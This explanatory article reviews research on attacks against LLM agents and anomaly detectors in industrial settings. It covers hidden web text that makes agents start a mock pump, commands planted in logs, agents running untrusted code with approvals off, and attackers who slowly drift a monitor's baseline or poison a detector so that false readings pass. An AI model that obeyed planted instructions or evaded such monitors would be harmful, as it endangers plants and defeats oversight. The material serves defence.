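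The software developer Simon Willison calls the conditions that let an attacker steal data through an agent the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. As veganmosfet points out, starting the pump required only untrusted text and the ability to act. Blocking outgoing traffic helps prevent leaks but would not have stopped this attack.

Integrity failed first. The agent gave a stranger's text the same authority as the engineer's request, and the pump's tag then held a value that nobody had authorised. In the story, the machines then broke down, so availability was lost too. No data left the plant. However, a real attack might have to begin with a breach of confidentiality, because the hidden text named the tag exactly. The blogger knew the name from building the mock-up, but an outsider would have to discover or guess it.

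### Six models, one mock pump

Claude Sonnet 4 may have been unusually susceptible to the attack. In November 2025, veganmosfet tried it on six other models in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, using a small home-made agent that could fetch web pages, read files and operate a new mock SCADA system over MCP. The user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a web page containing invisible text. The attack succeeded if the agent then switched on the pump without asking.

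The agent had standing instructions to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the description of the write tool included a warning that it controlled real industrial equipment. The agent had no permission dialogue, so only the model's own judgement could stop an unsafe command.

All six models switched on the pump. They ranged from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, small enough to run on the blogger's own computer, to OpenAI's GPT-5. One hidden text worked on all four open models. GPT-4o required a different one, and GPT-5 took noticeably more effort because it refused to write without explicit permission until the attacker disguised the request. The blogger concludes that bigger models are harder to fool, which is roughly right, but size can't be the whole explanation because the text that worked on the 4-billion-parameter model also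 worked on an open model with 230 billion.

The test favoured the attacker, who could rewrite the text until it worked and who reported successes without a success rate. It shows that each model could be fooled, but not that a plant should expect an attack to work on the first try. When asked afterwards why it had not sought permission, GPT-5 replied that it should never act on such outside instructions, so a model may evidently break a rule that it can state.

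### Logs and other text that nobody thinks of as a message

The benchmark *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) suggests that keeping the assistant away from e-mail and the web, and letting it read only what the plant's own computers produce, would not be enough to protect it. *LogJack* tested agents that read the logs of cloud servers, diagnose faults and run commands to repair them. The agents were not tested in a factory and had no machinery to control.

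Programs write these logs, but people can influence what goes into them. When a user's input causes an error, the program typically records that input in the error message. Anyone who can trigger such an error therefore needs no special access to put a sentence where the agent will read it.

The benchmark has 42 logs and similar records, 32 with planted instructions and 10 harmless. In April 2026, Shah tested eight models five times on each record and intercepted their commands before they could run. In one set of trials, Shah told the agent it could investigate and fix problems, and in another, to report its findings and execute no fixes.

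| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued it despite being told not to execute fixes | Issued a dangerous command after a harmless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
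| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows mistakes made with no attacker present, in the trials that allowed fixes. Some harmless records described repairs that somebody had already completed, to test whether the agent would repeat them. A maintenance agent that carries out every step in an old work order would be dangerous in the same way.

Models sometimes issued dangerous commands even after recognising an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 of 160 trials and never issued the planted command, yet it issued some other dangerous command in 31 of them. It issued none after the harmless records, so the planted text probably had some effect. But Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of the attack trials, slightly less often than after harmless records, so much of the text's apparent influence may be the model's general tendency to try to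 fix problems. Both comparisons are rough, because the records differed in content and Shah identified dangerous commands by unvalidated pattern matching.

Commercial filters were little help. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 planted texts, Google's caught none, and Amazon's does not inspect the results of tool calls. Each filter recognised the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log entries. Shah argues that filters learn to spot blunt commands to ignore previous instructions, and that timestamps and service names make a planted command look like routine maintenance. The models had a similar weakness. In five trials of each, GPT-4o always resisted one crude instruction and always obeyed one that resembled a company repair procedure.

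Many kinds of text in a factory could carry a hidden instruction. A contractor can type into a work order, and an agent may read it days later when it plans a repair. Alarm messages often combine fixed wording with a device name or an operator's comment. Tag descriptions may come from a spreadsheet that an outside engineering firm filled in years ago, and an agent needs them to know which tag controls which pump. Supplier files, such as datasheets and delivery documents, come from outside the company. Manuals in a maintenance agent's library can also carry an instruction, and one agent can pass an instruction on to another.

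Nobody has tested most of these attacks in a plant, but office software offers a close parallel. The security company Reco planted a false internal note in a customer record and let an agent running Anthropic's Claude Fable read it. The agent's instructions told it to treat the contents of such fields as data and never to follow instructions in them, but it followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals. The description field in a work order would reach an agent in much the same way.

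### Resistance in late 2026

Developers have since replaced all the models in the two pump experiments, and the newer ones are considerably harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in automated tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train the model, so the score may overstate its resistance. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13%, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Its failure rate is about 14 times Astra's, so a plant can lose much of the improvement by choosing another model from the same family.

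Models resist direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction, much better than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate at about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. The indirect rate is more relevant to an agent that mostly reads other people's documents.

An outside test of Astra was less reassuring. The security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its public contests. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier contest that Gray Swan described, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Some attacks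 succeeded against every model. The scenarios included smart-home controllers, which are probably the closest these tests have come to an industrial plant.

The success rate of these attacks depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time on a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, the later Opus 4.8 failed as a browser agent in about 31% of tests without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. A home-made agent like the one in the November experiment has no such safeguards unless its builder adds them.

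In September 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. These results were becoming outdated by December, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 in November.

Determined attackers could still get past agents' defences in mid-2026. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 ten times to summarise a software repository that contained a planted text. In two runs the model inspected the suspicious code and refused to run it, and in four the attack triggered Anthropic's safety classifiers, but in others the agent ran untrusted code. A week later, in *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 and Gpt-5.6-Sol*, veganmosfet (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could make the same mistake. Both models ran with approvals switched off,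 which has the same effect as the engineer choosing "always accept".

### How small failure rates add up

A failure rate of 0.21%, which is what Astra's 99.79% amounts to, sounds negligible. But an attacker who wants to start a pump needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

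1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts are independent and each has a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 2% in 10 attempts, 19% in 100 and 88% in 1,000. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, it is 25% in 10 attempts and 95% in 100.

Each time the agent reads the planted text counts as one attempt, so the attacker may not have to do anything further. An agent that reads a tag description every hour will read a sentence planted there about 330 times in two weeks. At Astra's rate, the formula gives a 50% chance of at least one success.

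That figure is probably too high, because the attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. From 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. Differences between scenarios would explain the gap. Suppose attacks always fail in half the scenarios and succeed one time in ten in the rest. The average rate is then 5%, and the formula predicts near-certain success after a hundred attempts, but the true figure cannot exceed 50%. GPT-4o's results in LogJack, where it resisted one text every time and obeyed another every time, fit this explanation. A tag description that has failed a hundred times will therefore quite likely keep failing.

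An attacker who can see what went wrong may do better than the formula predicts. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that attacks revised after each failure succeeded 47.8% of the time against one model, compared with 32.9% for fixed attacks. But each failed attempt leaves evidence in a document, and the model may report it. A report helps the plant only if it reaches somebody who will look for the source.

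### Read-only access and confirmation

After the first demonstration, veganmosfet recommended making access read-only by default, requiring explicit confirmation of any action, and treating everything the agent reads as potentially hostile. In the November post, the blogger also advised removing every write tool from the MCP server and disabling writes in the SCADA system itself. The blogger calls these measures hard guardrails, in contrast to soft ones such as instructions to the model.

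The experiments largely support that preference. Soft guardrails can help a lot, but they are less reliable than removing the write tool, which no model can then misuse. In LogJack, one instruction not to execute fixes reduced the rate at which most models issued the planted command to zero or nearly zero, but Llama still issued it in 30% of trials. The warnings in the November experiment stopped none of the six models.

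An agent with read-only access can only advise. This would be tolerable for the curing oven in the earlier example, since a supervisor could type in a new temperature a few times a day. A process that needs continual adjustment would lose most of the agent's benefit. A plant could reasonably keep its LLM agents read-only and let agents that read no text, such as Yokogawa's at the Fadhili gas plant, write to the controls. The plant would still have to watch for text that led an LLM to give bad advice, or to look up confidential data as Reco's agent did.

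Confirming every action keeps the agent useful but takes up people's attention. An agent that proposes a change every ten seconds would ask for approval 2,880 times in an eight-hour shift, and people would soon stop reading the questions. Confirmation works best when an action is out of place. An engineer who had asked for a summary of a salary request would probably have noticed a question about a pump. The same question would be much easier to approve by mistake during a maintenance job, after twenty legitimate ones. It therefore makes sense to allow reads without confirmation, require confirmation for writes, and remove the "always accept" option for anything that moves equipment.

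A less strict version of the same remedy is to let the model decide when it needs approval. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though the tests did not focus on prompt injection. A written confirmation policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which had less room to improve.

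Limiting what an agent can do after reading a text is more practical than treating all text as hostile, because an agent that ignored everything in a work order could not do its job. The engineer could have used one assistant for e-mail and another for SCADA, though this would have been somewhat less convenient. Chen and colleagues found that a filter on the agent's tools reduced the success rate of both fixed and adaptive attacks to 0.4%. Such a filter helps less when the legitimate task needs the tool that the attacker wants to use.

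For those tasks, Shah recommends a separate program that assesses the risk of each proposed command, whether or not anyone has noticed an injection. Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor if the attacker can't reach it and every action has to pass through it. In a plant, it has to cover more than the permitted range of each value. The oven's PLC can reject a temperature above 210 °C, but "on" is always a valid value for a pump. In veganmosfet's story, the command was wrong because the pump was never supposed to run in that phase of the process. An engineer can write that condition into the PLC as a fixed rule, and the PLC will then block the pump from starting, whatever the agent has read.

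## A maintenance agent given false readings and false manuals

A rule in the PLC can block the pump because an engineer knows in advance when the pump must not run. Most maintenance decisions are harder to check. Replacing a bearing is always permitted, but whether it is the right decision depends on how worn the bearing is. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built a reference monitor that accounts for wear by comparing the agent's decisions with physical evidence. The attacker in their tests could plant false passages in the agent's manuals, slightly alter the sensor readings, or do both.

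### The agent and its attacker

The agent decides when jet engines need maintenance. A small neural network reads 30 cycles of sensor data (a cycle is roughly one flight) and predicts the engine's remaining useful life, which is the number of cycles before it fails. An LLM takes this prediction, looks up a procedure in a library of 500 manual passages and makes a tool call that raises a work order. The order specifies an urgency level (maintain now, inspect or no action) and details such as the parts, the technician and the time slot.

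The attacker wants either to prevent a repair that a failing engine needs or to trigger maintenance on a healthy one. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that a missed failure costs $50,000 and an unnecessary repair $200.

Most of the results come from 10,196 windows of readings from 100 test engines in C-MAPSS, a NASA collection of simulated engine data. No physical engine was used. The main LLM was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, which answered 300 queries for each kind of attack.

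The text attack used 200 false passages that tried to change the urgency of the order, and another 200 that changed the part number, the technician's certification or the time slot, but not the urgency. The sensor attack added one fixed pattern of small changes to every window. This moved the predicted life by 65 cycles on average and, with no defence, turned 70% of healthy windows into false alarms. Because the same pattern works on every window, the attacker does not need to calculate anything while the plant is running.

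### Two checks outside the agent

The first check runs before the LLM and relies on the fact that wear does not reverse itself. Without a repair, an engine's remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle. The monitor therefore takes up to 30 of its most recent accepted predictions for the engine and brings each one up to date:

expected life = median of (earlier prediction − cycles since that prediction)

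If the new prediction differs from the expected remaining life by more than a tolerance, the monitor skips the LLM and sends the case to a human maintenance planner. Suppose the expected remaining life is 90 cycles and the tolerance is 20. A prediction of 80 passes, but one of 25 goes to the planner, because no engine ages 65 cycles in one flight. The same test catches an engine that should have 15 cycles left and suddenly appears to have 90. Predictions never exceed 125 cycles, so the monitor allows a new engine to stay at that level for a while.

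Arunkumar and colleagues call this check a physics clock. A simpler version, which only required predictions to stay within a fixed range, could not detect suppression because 90 cycles is a normal value for some engines.

The tolerance depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept, which in the main tests was 5% of an unattacked engine's windows. Calibrating it is hard because consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles and a wrongly rejected prediction never enters the history, so one false alarm can start a run of them. When the researchers calibrated on individual windows and kept only five predictions in the history, the monitor escalated 14% of clean windows. When they calibrated on whole engine lifetimes and kept 30 predictions, it escalated 2.7%. At the 5% setting, the guarantee requires records from at least 19 comparable machines, which many plants won't have.

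The second check runs after the LLM has chosen an action. A fixed rule works out the urgency from the predicted life, and a validator rejects any tool call with a different urgency. To allow for prediction errors, the rule uses an interval of 27.89 cycles either side of the prediction. This width was chosen so that the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time on similar, unattacked data. If the lower end of the interval is below 25 cycles, the rule orders immediate maintenance. If it is above 60, the rule orders no action. Otherwise, the rule orders an inspection.

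The paper prints a different rule, in which maintenance is urgent only if the *top* of the interval is below 25. That can't be the rule behind the results, since it would require a predicted life of less than minus 2.89 cycles. The paper's calculation of how far an attacker must push a healthy engine's predicted life uses the bottom of the interval. The rule evidently used leans towards early maintenance, because it sends in any engine with a predicted life below about 53 cycles.

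In the paper's example, an engine has a predicted life of 70 cycles, with an interval of about 42 to 98, so the rule calls for an inspection. A false service bulletin causes the LLM to order immediate maintenance instead. The LLM still reports the 70 cycles correctly, so a check on the number alone would pass the order. The validator rejects the order because it compares the LLM's decision with the rule's. The LLM then tries once more, and if that fails too, the case goes to a person.

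### What the checks stopped

The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Qwen3-14B and how often the defence sent a case to a person when there was no attack. A provenance check tracks whether a value in a tool call came from retrieved text.

| Defence | False urgency in a manual | Other false details in a manual | Altered sensors | Sensors and manual together | Escalated without an attack |
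|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 76% | 0% | 52% | n/a |
| Decision rule in the prompt | 29% | 18% | 54% | 67% | n/a |
| Prompt and provenance check | 29% | 0% | 54% | 67% | 0% |
| Prompt and clock | 26% | 16% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Prompt and validator | 0% | 18% | 88% | 88% | 0% |
| Prompt, clock and validator | 0% | 16% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 8% |

The undefended agent's 0% on altered sensors is misleading. Without the decision rule in its prompt, Qwen scheduled an overhaul in all 300 unattacked cases regardless of the prediction, so altering the prediction could not change its answer. The scoring never counts an overhaul as harmful.

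Used on its own, the validator raised the sensor attack's success rate from 54% to 88%, because it applied the rule to a falsified prediction and enforced the wrong decision. Without the validator, the LLM had hedged by ordering an inspection in 102 of the 300 attacked cases, and the validator overruled it. A check on decisions therefore needs a separate check on the evidence behind them.

With the validator, false-urgency attacks succeed 0% of the time by construction, as Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge. They count a text attack as successful if it makes the urgency differ from the rule's answer, and the validator rejects any urgency that differs. The experiment confirms only that their code reliably rejects these mismatches.

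The LLM may not need to choose the urgency at all. Qwen and four other open models broke the three-line rule in 41% to 65% of unattacked cases, mostly by choosing an inspection when the rule called for something more definite. All five complied after one correction. A plant could get the same result more simply by letting the rule set the urgency. The LLM would still find the procedure, choose the parts and write the order, which is the paper's justification for keeping it.

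The two checks offer almost no protection for those other details, but the provenance check stopped every false part number, technician and time slot. However, with all the defences running, 24% of the queries under this attack went to a person. The provenance check did nothing against altered sensors, because the false prediction comes from a source the agent is supposed to trust.

### False readings that agree with each other

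The physics clock checks whether readings are consistent with other information about the same machine. Power engineers have long used such checks to find faulty meters, and the mathematics shows which false readings the checks cannot detect.

Let z be the list of readings, x the true state of the plant, H a matrix that describes how each reading depends on that state, and e the ordinary measurement error. Then

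z = Hx + e

The check finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings, usually by least squares, and calculates the gap z − Hx̂. A large gap suggests that at least one reading is wrong. Now suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state that the attacker wants to fake. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new gap is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. Liu, Ning and Reiter published this result for power grids in 2009. An attacker needs to know H and control enough of the meters, and *Degradation-based Energy Management for Microgrids in the Presence of Energy Storage Elements* (2025) warns that complete knowledge of a grid lets an attacker craft false data in this way.

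For example, suppose the curing oven has two thermometers that both correctly read 180 °C. The best estimate of the oven's temperature is the average of the two readings. If the attacker adds 20 degrees to one thermometer's reading, the readings are 200 and 180, and the best estimate is 190, which is 10 degrees from each. If the attacker adds 20 degrees to both, the best estimate is 200, which matches both readings.

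A third thermometer helps only if the attacker can't reach it and the engineer knows which one is protected. With two false readings of 200 and a true one of 180, the best fit is about 193. The false readings are about 7 degrees from it and the true one is about 13, so a program that discards the worst-fitting reading would discard the true one. If the engineer treats the protected thermometer as the reference, the attacker can't fake a different temperature without creating a gap between the false readings and the reference. A larger plant needs enough protected sensors to determine its whole state.

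*Digital Twins for Moving Target Defense Validation in AC Microgrids* (2023) describes a simulation in which an attacker falsified data at all four generators in a microgrid at once, disrupting how they shared the load.

### An attacker who knows the threshold

The clock constrains the attacker further, because a false reading now has to agree with the engine's history. Arunkumar and colleagues compared the clock with other defences, first against the fixed pattern of sensor changes and then against an attacker who knew each defence's threshold and stayed just inside it. The figures are the share of healthy windows that the attacker could turn into false alarms.

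| Defence | Fixed attack | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Train the predictor on altered readings | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Escalate when several predictors disagree | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Escalate when readings are far from normal (Mahalanobis detector) | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics clock | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a window of sensor readings lies from normal data, accounting for how the sensors usually vary together. It was perfect against the fixed attack but failed half the time against the adaptive one, which is a good reason to distrust any detector tested only on attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

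The clock's 4.6% applies to an attacker who gets only one window, preceded by a history free of false values. A patient attacker can do much better by lowering the prediction a little at a time, because each false value that passes enters the history and helps the next one pass. An idealised attacker of this kind reached a false alarm on 63.8% of healthy windows. The authors calculate that bringing a healthy engine down to the point of urgent maintenance takes at least four windows. The Mahalanobis detector has no history to corrupt, so the clock's large advantage over it may well disappear once an attack lasts more than a few flights, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

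This slow drift is like heating both thermometers, since the attacker moves the reading and its reference together. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (2026) describes a similar attack on electrical systems, called a ramp attack, in which a slowly growing error imitates a rising load and makes the controller shift power incorrectly.

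The natural remedy is a reference the attacker cannot write to. When the researchers updated the clock's history only at inspections every 25 cycles, the patient attacker's reach fell from 63.8% to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, worse than in the original design, because the reference had become too old to track the engine.

Suppressing maintenance was harder than raising a false alarm, which is fortunate given the assumed costs. The attacker could typically move a prediction down by 67 cycles but up by only 9. This difference is specific to that predictor, and another might be easier to push up. The clock worked less well on harder data. A single-window attacker could suppress maintenance in 9.9% of critical windows for simulated engines with varied operating conditions, and in 18.3% for real records from an air compressor unit on the Porto metro. The metro data contained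 only two failures, too few for the clock's false-alarm guarantee to apply.

All these attacks compromise integrity first, by corrupting the manuals or the sensor data and then the maintenance decision. They reduce availability when a neglected engine breaks down or a healthy one is taken out of service. The study did not cover data theft, but an adaptive attacker has to know the predictor and the thresholds, probably from an earlier breach of confidentiality.

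### Escalation as a target

The monitor also gives attackers a new way to reduce availability. An attacker who can't change the agent's decisions can still make every reading look suspicious. Arunkumar and colleagues calculated sensor changes that forced the monitor to escalate 96.1% of queries. This left the agent making very few decisions, though none were wrong.

They assume that each escalation takes a planner half an hour and costs $45. For an agent that makes 100 decisions a day, the attack would create 48 hours of planner work a day, compared with four hours at the 8% escalation rate in the table. In normal use, the defence looks well worth the cost. When the attacker supplied both false readings and false manuals, the average cost per decision was $55 with the two checks, $587 with only the decision rule in the prompt and $1,065 with no defence.

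A monitor that silently blocked doubtful actions would avoid the extra work of escalation, but an attacker could then use it to suppress repairs without anyone noticing. Escalation makes the attack conspicuous, and a sudden rise in escalations across the whole fleet would be good evidence of one. The paper proposes a statistical test for such a rise and a limit on escalations per machine, but evaluates neither.

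A plant that sets a limit also has to decide what happens to the cases above it. If the monitor lets them through, the attacker can change decisions again, and if it holds them, machines go without maintenance. Planners facing 96 cases a day might start approving them unread, as the engineer with the "always accept" button did. The plant would probably be safer returning temporarily to fixed maintenance intervals, which need no sensor readings.

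### Testing each action on a copy of the grid

An overloaded power line may need action before a person can respond, whereas a maintenance order can usually wait. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a verifier for LLM agents that run energy systems. They tested it mainly on a simulated electricity network in which some lines were already overloaded. The verifier tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulator before the action takes effect. It allows the action only if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. After a rejection, the LLM can propose another action, with up to three proposals in each of eight steps.

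The verifier checks every line because the total overload can fall even when an action makes one line dangerously worse. If two lines each have an overload of 10, an action that changes them to 19 and 0.1 reduces the total from 20 to 19.1 but nearly doubles the overload on one line. In 120 cases designed to have this pattern, a check on the total allowed 43 harmful actions, while SiLR allowed none.

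Zhou and colleagues also tested an overly strict verifier, which admitted only actions that cleared every overload at once. With it, the agent recovered the network in none of 21 episodes, because each recovery needed several steps. The agent recovered the network in all 21 episodes when it used SiLR, and in one when it had no verifier.

They then let an attacker rewrite the agent's standing instructions and add false text to everything it read throughout each episode. None of the 60 attacked episodes counted as a success for the attacker, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 6%. Rejections rose sharply under prompt injection, though the paper gives no figure. Each rejection uses up a proposal, so the verifier protects the network's integrity partly by making the agent less useful, much as ConfGuard does through escalation.

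The definition of success is also narrow. An attack succeeded only if it left the network worse off than if the agent had done nothing, or made the system report a recovery that had not happened. One attack told the agent to make tiny, harmless adjustments that would never clear the overloads, and it would count as a failure even if the agent obeyed. The 5% tolerance can also compound, so eight admitted actions could in principle increase one overload by 48%.

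The result is closer to ConfGuard's 0% against false manuals than to its results against false sensors. The attacker could falsify what the LLM read, but the verifier took the network's true state directly from the simulator. In a real grid, the verifier would have to build its copy of the network's state from meter readings, which an attacker may be able to falsify.

### Microgrids that act on false readings

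A microgrid is a small local power network that can run on its own. Some have a digital twin, a computer model that sensor data keep in step with the real equipment. Coulibaly and Hamlich (2026), in *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance*, describe an earlier microgrid twin that cut off some of its users (shed load) after an attacker supplied false frequency readings. They cite *On the Implementation of IoT-Based Digital Twin for Networked Microgrids Resiliency* (Saad, Faddel and colleagues, 2020), but its abstract reports that the twin countered coordinated false data and denial-of-service attacks, so the evidence for this case is doubtful.

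Simulations support the general point better. In *A Cyber-Physical Architecture for Microgrids based on Deep learning and LORA Technology* (2023), a simulated attacker reduced the reported demand at ten busy points in an isolated microgrid by 70%. The control centre's readings then showed a false surplus of 1,470 kW. The generators could not reduce their output fast enough, so the control centre ordered one to shut down. The frequency then left its permitted range, and the only remedy was to cut off some of the load. The simulation assumed that nobody detected the attack.

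In *Real-Time Simulation of a Resilient Control Center for Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2024), an attacker falsified one signal, the reported position of a circuit breaker that connected the microgrid to the main grid. This was enough to make the control centre disconnect a load unnecessarily. The load stayed on when a detector was running.

In both simulations, a loss of integrity in the readings led to a loss of availability for users, and the control centre responded sensibly to the data it had. A verifier like SiLR might not have helped, because shutting down a generator looks safe on a copy of the grid that contains the same false surplus. *Digital Twin-Based Cooperative Control Techniques for Secure and Intelligent Operation* (Ahmed, 2021), a dissertation from the same university as the disputed twin, gives each controller a mode in which it uses only local information. This mode protects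 a controller against false data from its neighbours, but not against a false reading on its own meter.

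## Poisoning models that learn from plant data

The patient attacker in the ConfGuard tests succeeded because the monitor judged each new prediction against a history that included the false ones it had already accepted. Any model that keeps learning from plant data, as many do to keep up with drift, has the same weakness. An attacker can supply readings that are each only slightly wrong until the model accepts one that would once have raised an alarm.

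### How a baseline drifts

Suppose the curing oven in the earlier example has a sensor at its entrance that measures how warm the brackets are, normally 20 °C. The agent lowers the oven's target when warm brackets arrive, because they need less heating. A simple detector keeps a baseline m for this sensor and updates it after every reading x that it accepts:

m′ = (1 − a)m + ax

With a = 0.01, the new baseline is 99% old baseline and 1% new reading. If a reading is 3 degrees or more from the baseline, the detector discards it and raises an alarm.

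An attacker who wants undercured brackets would like to report 35 °C. On the first day that reading is 15 degrees from the baseline and raises an alarm. The attacker therefore keeps reporting values just under 3 degrees above the current baseline, and each one moves it by

m′ − m = a(x − m) ≈ 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 degrees

At that rate, shifting the baseline by 15 degrees takes about 500 updates. The attacker can act sooner, because a reading of 35 °C passes once the baseline reaches 32 °C, which takes about 400 updates. With one update a minute, that is less than seven hours.

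A smaller a slows the attacker down, but it also slows the detector's response to real changes. If the true temperature rises by r degrees per update, the baseline ends up r/a degrees behind it. The detector raises no alarm only while that lag is below 3 degrees, so the fastest real drift it can follow is 3a degrees per update, or 0.03 when a is 0.01. An attacker can poison the baseline at up to the same rate, so no value of a lets the detector follow real drift while resisting poisoning at the same speed.

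A fixed outer limit helps somewhat. Suppose the factory hall never gets hotter than 30 °C and the detector rejects any reading above that, whatever the baseline. The attacker can still drag the baseline upwards, but the error cannot exceed 10 degrees, whereas without the limit it could keep growing.

The plant can get earlier warning by keeping a frozen reference, which is a copy of the baseline from the last time an engineer checked the sensor, and raising an alarm if the live baseline moves more than, say, 5 °C from it. Steady poisoning triggers the alarm after about 167 updates. An attacker who knows the rule can stop at a baseline of 25 °C, just short of triggering the alarm, and report up to 28 °C. A hot summer would also trigger it, and someone would then have to measure a few brackets with another thermometer before resetting the reference. Most of the protection comes from that measurement,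 because the attacker doesn't control the other thermometer.

### A detector retrained on false water levels

Detectors in real plants learn the relationships among many signals, which makes them harder to steer than a single baseline. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) showed that an attacker can sometimes steer them using one sensor. The work predates LLM agents in factories, but an agent that relies on such a detector is exposed to the same attack.

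Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short sequence of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. At each moment the detector takes the largest reconstruction error among all the signals. It raises an alarm if that error stays above a threshold throughout a detection window, so a brief spike doesn't trigger it. The researchers retrained it repeatedly on new readings, leaving out any that had raised an alarm.

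The attacker aimed to send the PLC a false water level without raising an alarm. For instance, if a full tank is reported as nearly empty, the PLC keeps filling it. The PLC and the detector received the same value, so the attacker could not send the detector a more normal-looking one. For the attack to succeed, the detector had to accept the poisoned readings and, after retraining, accept the planned attack as well as normal data. Kravchik and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, including when the plant would retrain it.

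They tried two ways of calculating the poison. With interpolation, they started from normal readings and tested a point halfway to the planned attack. If that point raised an alarm, they tried a smaller step. If not, they retrained the detector on it and took the next step from there. The back-gradient method works backwards through the detector's training to calculate how a small change in the poison would alter the detector's error on the planned attack.

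The tests used recordings from the SWaT water-treatment testbed and seven of its attacks, all of which falsified a tank's level. The recordings did not include the true levels during those attacks, so the researchers recreated the falsifications on normal data. Each detector covered only three or four signals.

| Readings in each sequence | Attacks hidden by interpolation (of 7) | Attacks hidden by the back-gradient method (of 7) |
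|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 |

With sequences of two readings, interpolation needed at most 11 poisoned samples, each long enough to cover a normal cycle of the signal. With sequences of 30 readings, it needed up to 39.

Ten months earlier, two of the same researchers had reported the opposite in *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), where an autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the same dataset. The later papers don't cite this result, so it is unclear what changed. The outcome evidently depends heavily on how the researchers configured the detector and the attacks, so plant operators should not assume that either result applies to their own equipment.

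The results depended on the detection threshold, which was 0.2 by default on data scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. At 0.2, two attacks in which the false level changed gradually needed only one or two poisoned samples. At 0.1, both methods failed on one of these attacks whenever the sequence was longer than two readings. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 caused no false alarms on this dataset, so the default gave the attacker much more leeway than necessary.

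Longer sequences also made poisoning harder but slightly reduced detection. The average F1 score fell from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40. Running two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long, also looked promising. On artificial signals, the larger of two attacks needed eight poisoned samples against the short-sequence detector alone and five against the long-sequence one, but 62 when either could raise the alarm. The network's last layer could not produce values beyond −1 and 1, so even an attacker with unlimited time could not train it to predict a level outside that range.

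### From a missed alarm to a shutdown

Unlike recorded data, a running plant reacts to poisoning. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated the attack on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The simulated plant shuts down whenever a pressure, temperature or level passes a safety limit, and the attacker wanted to force a shutdown without warning.

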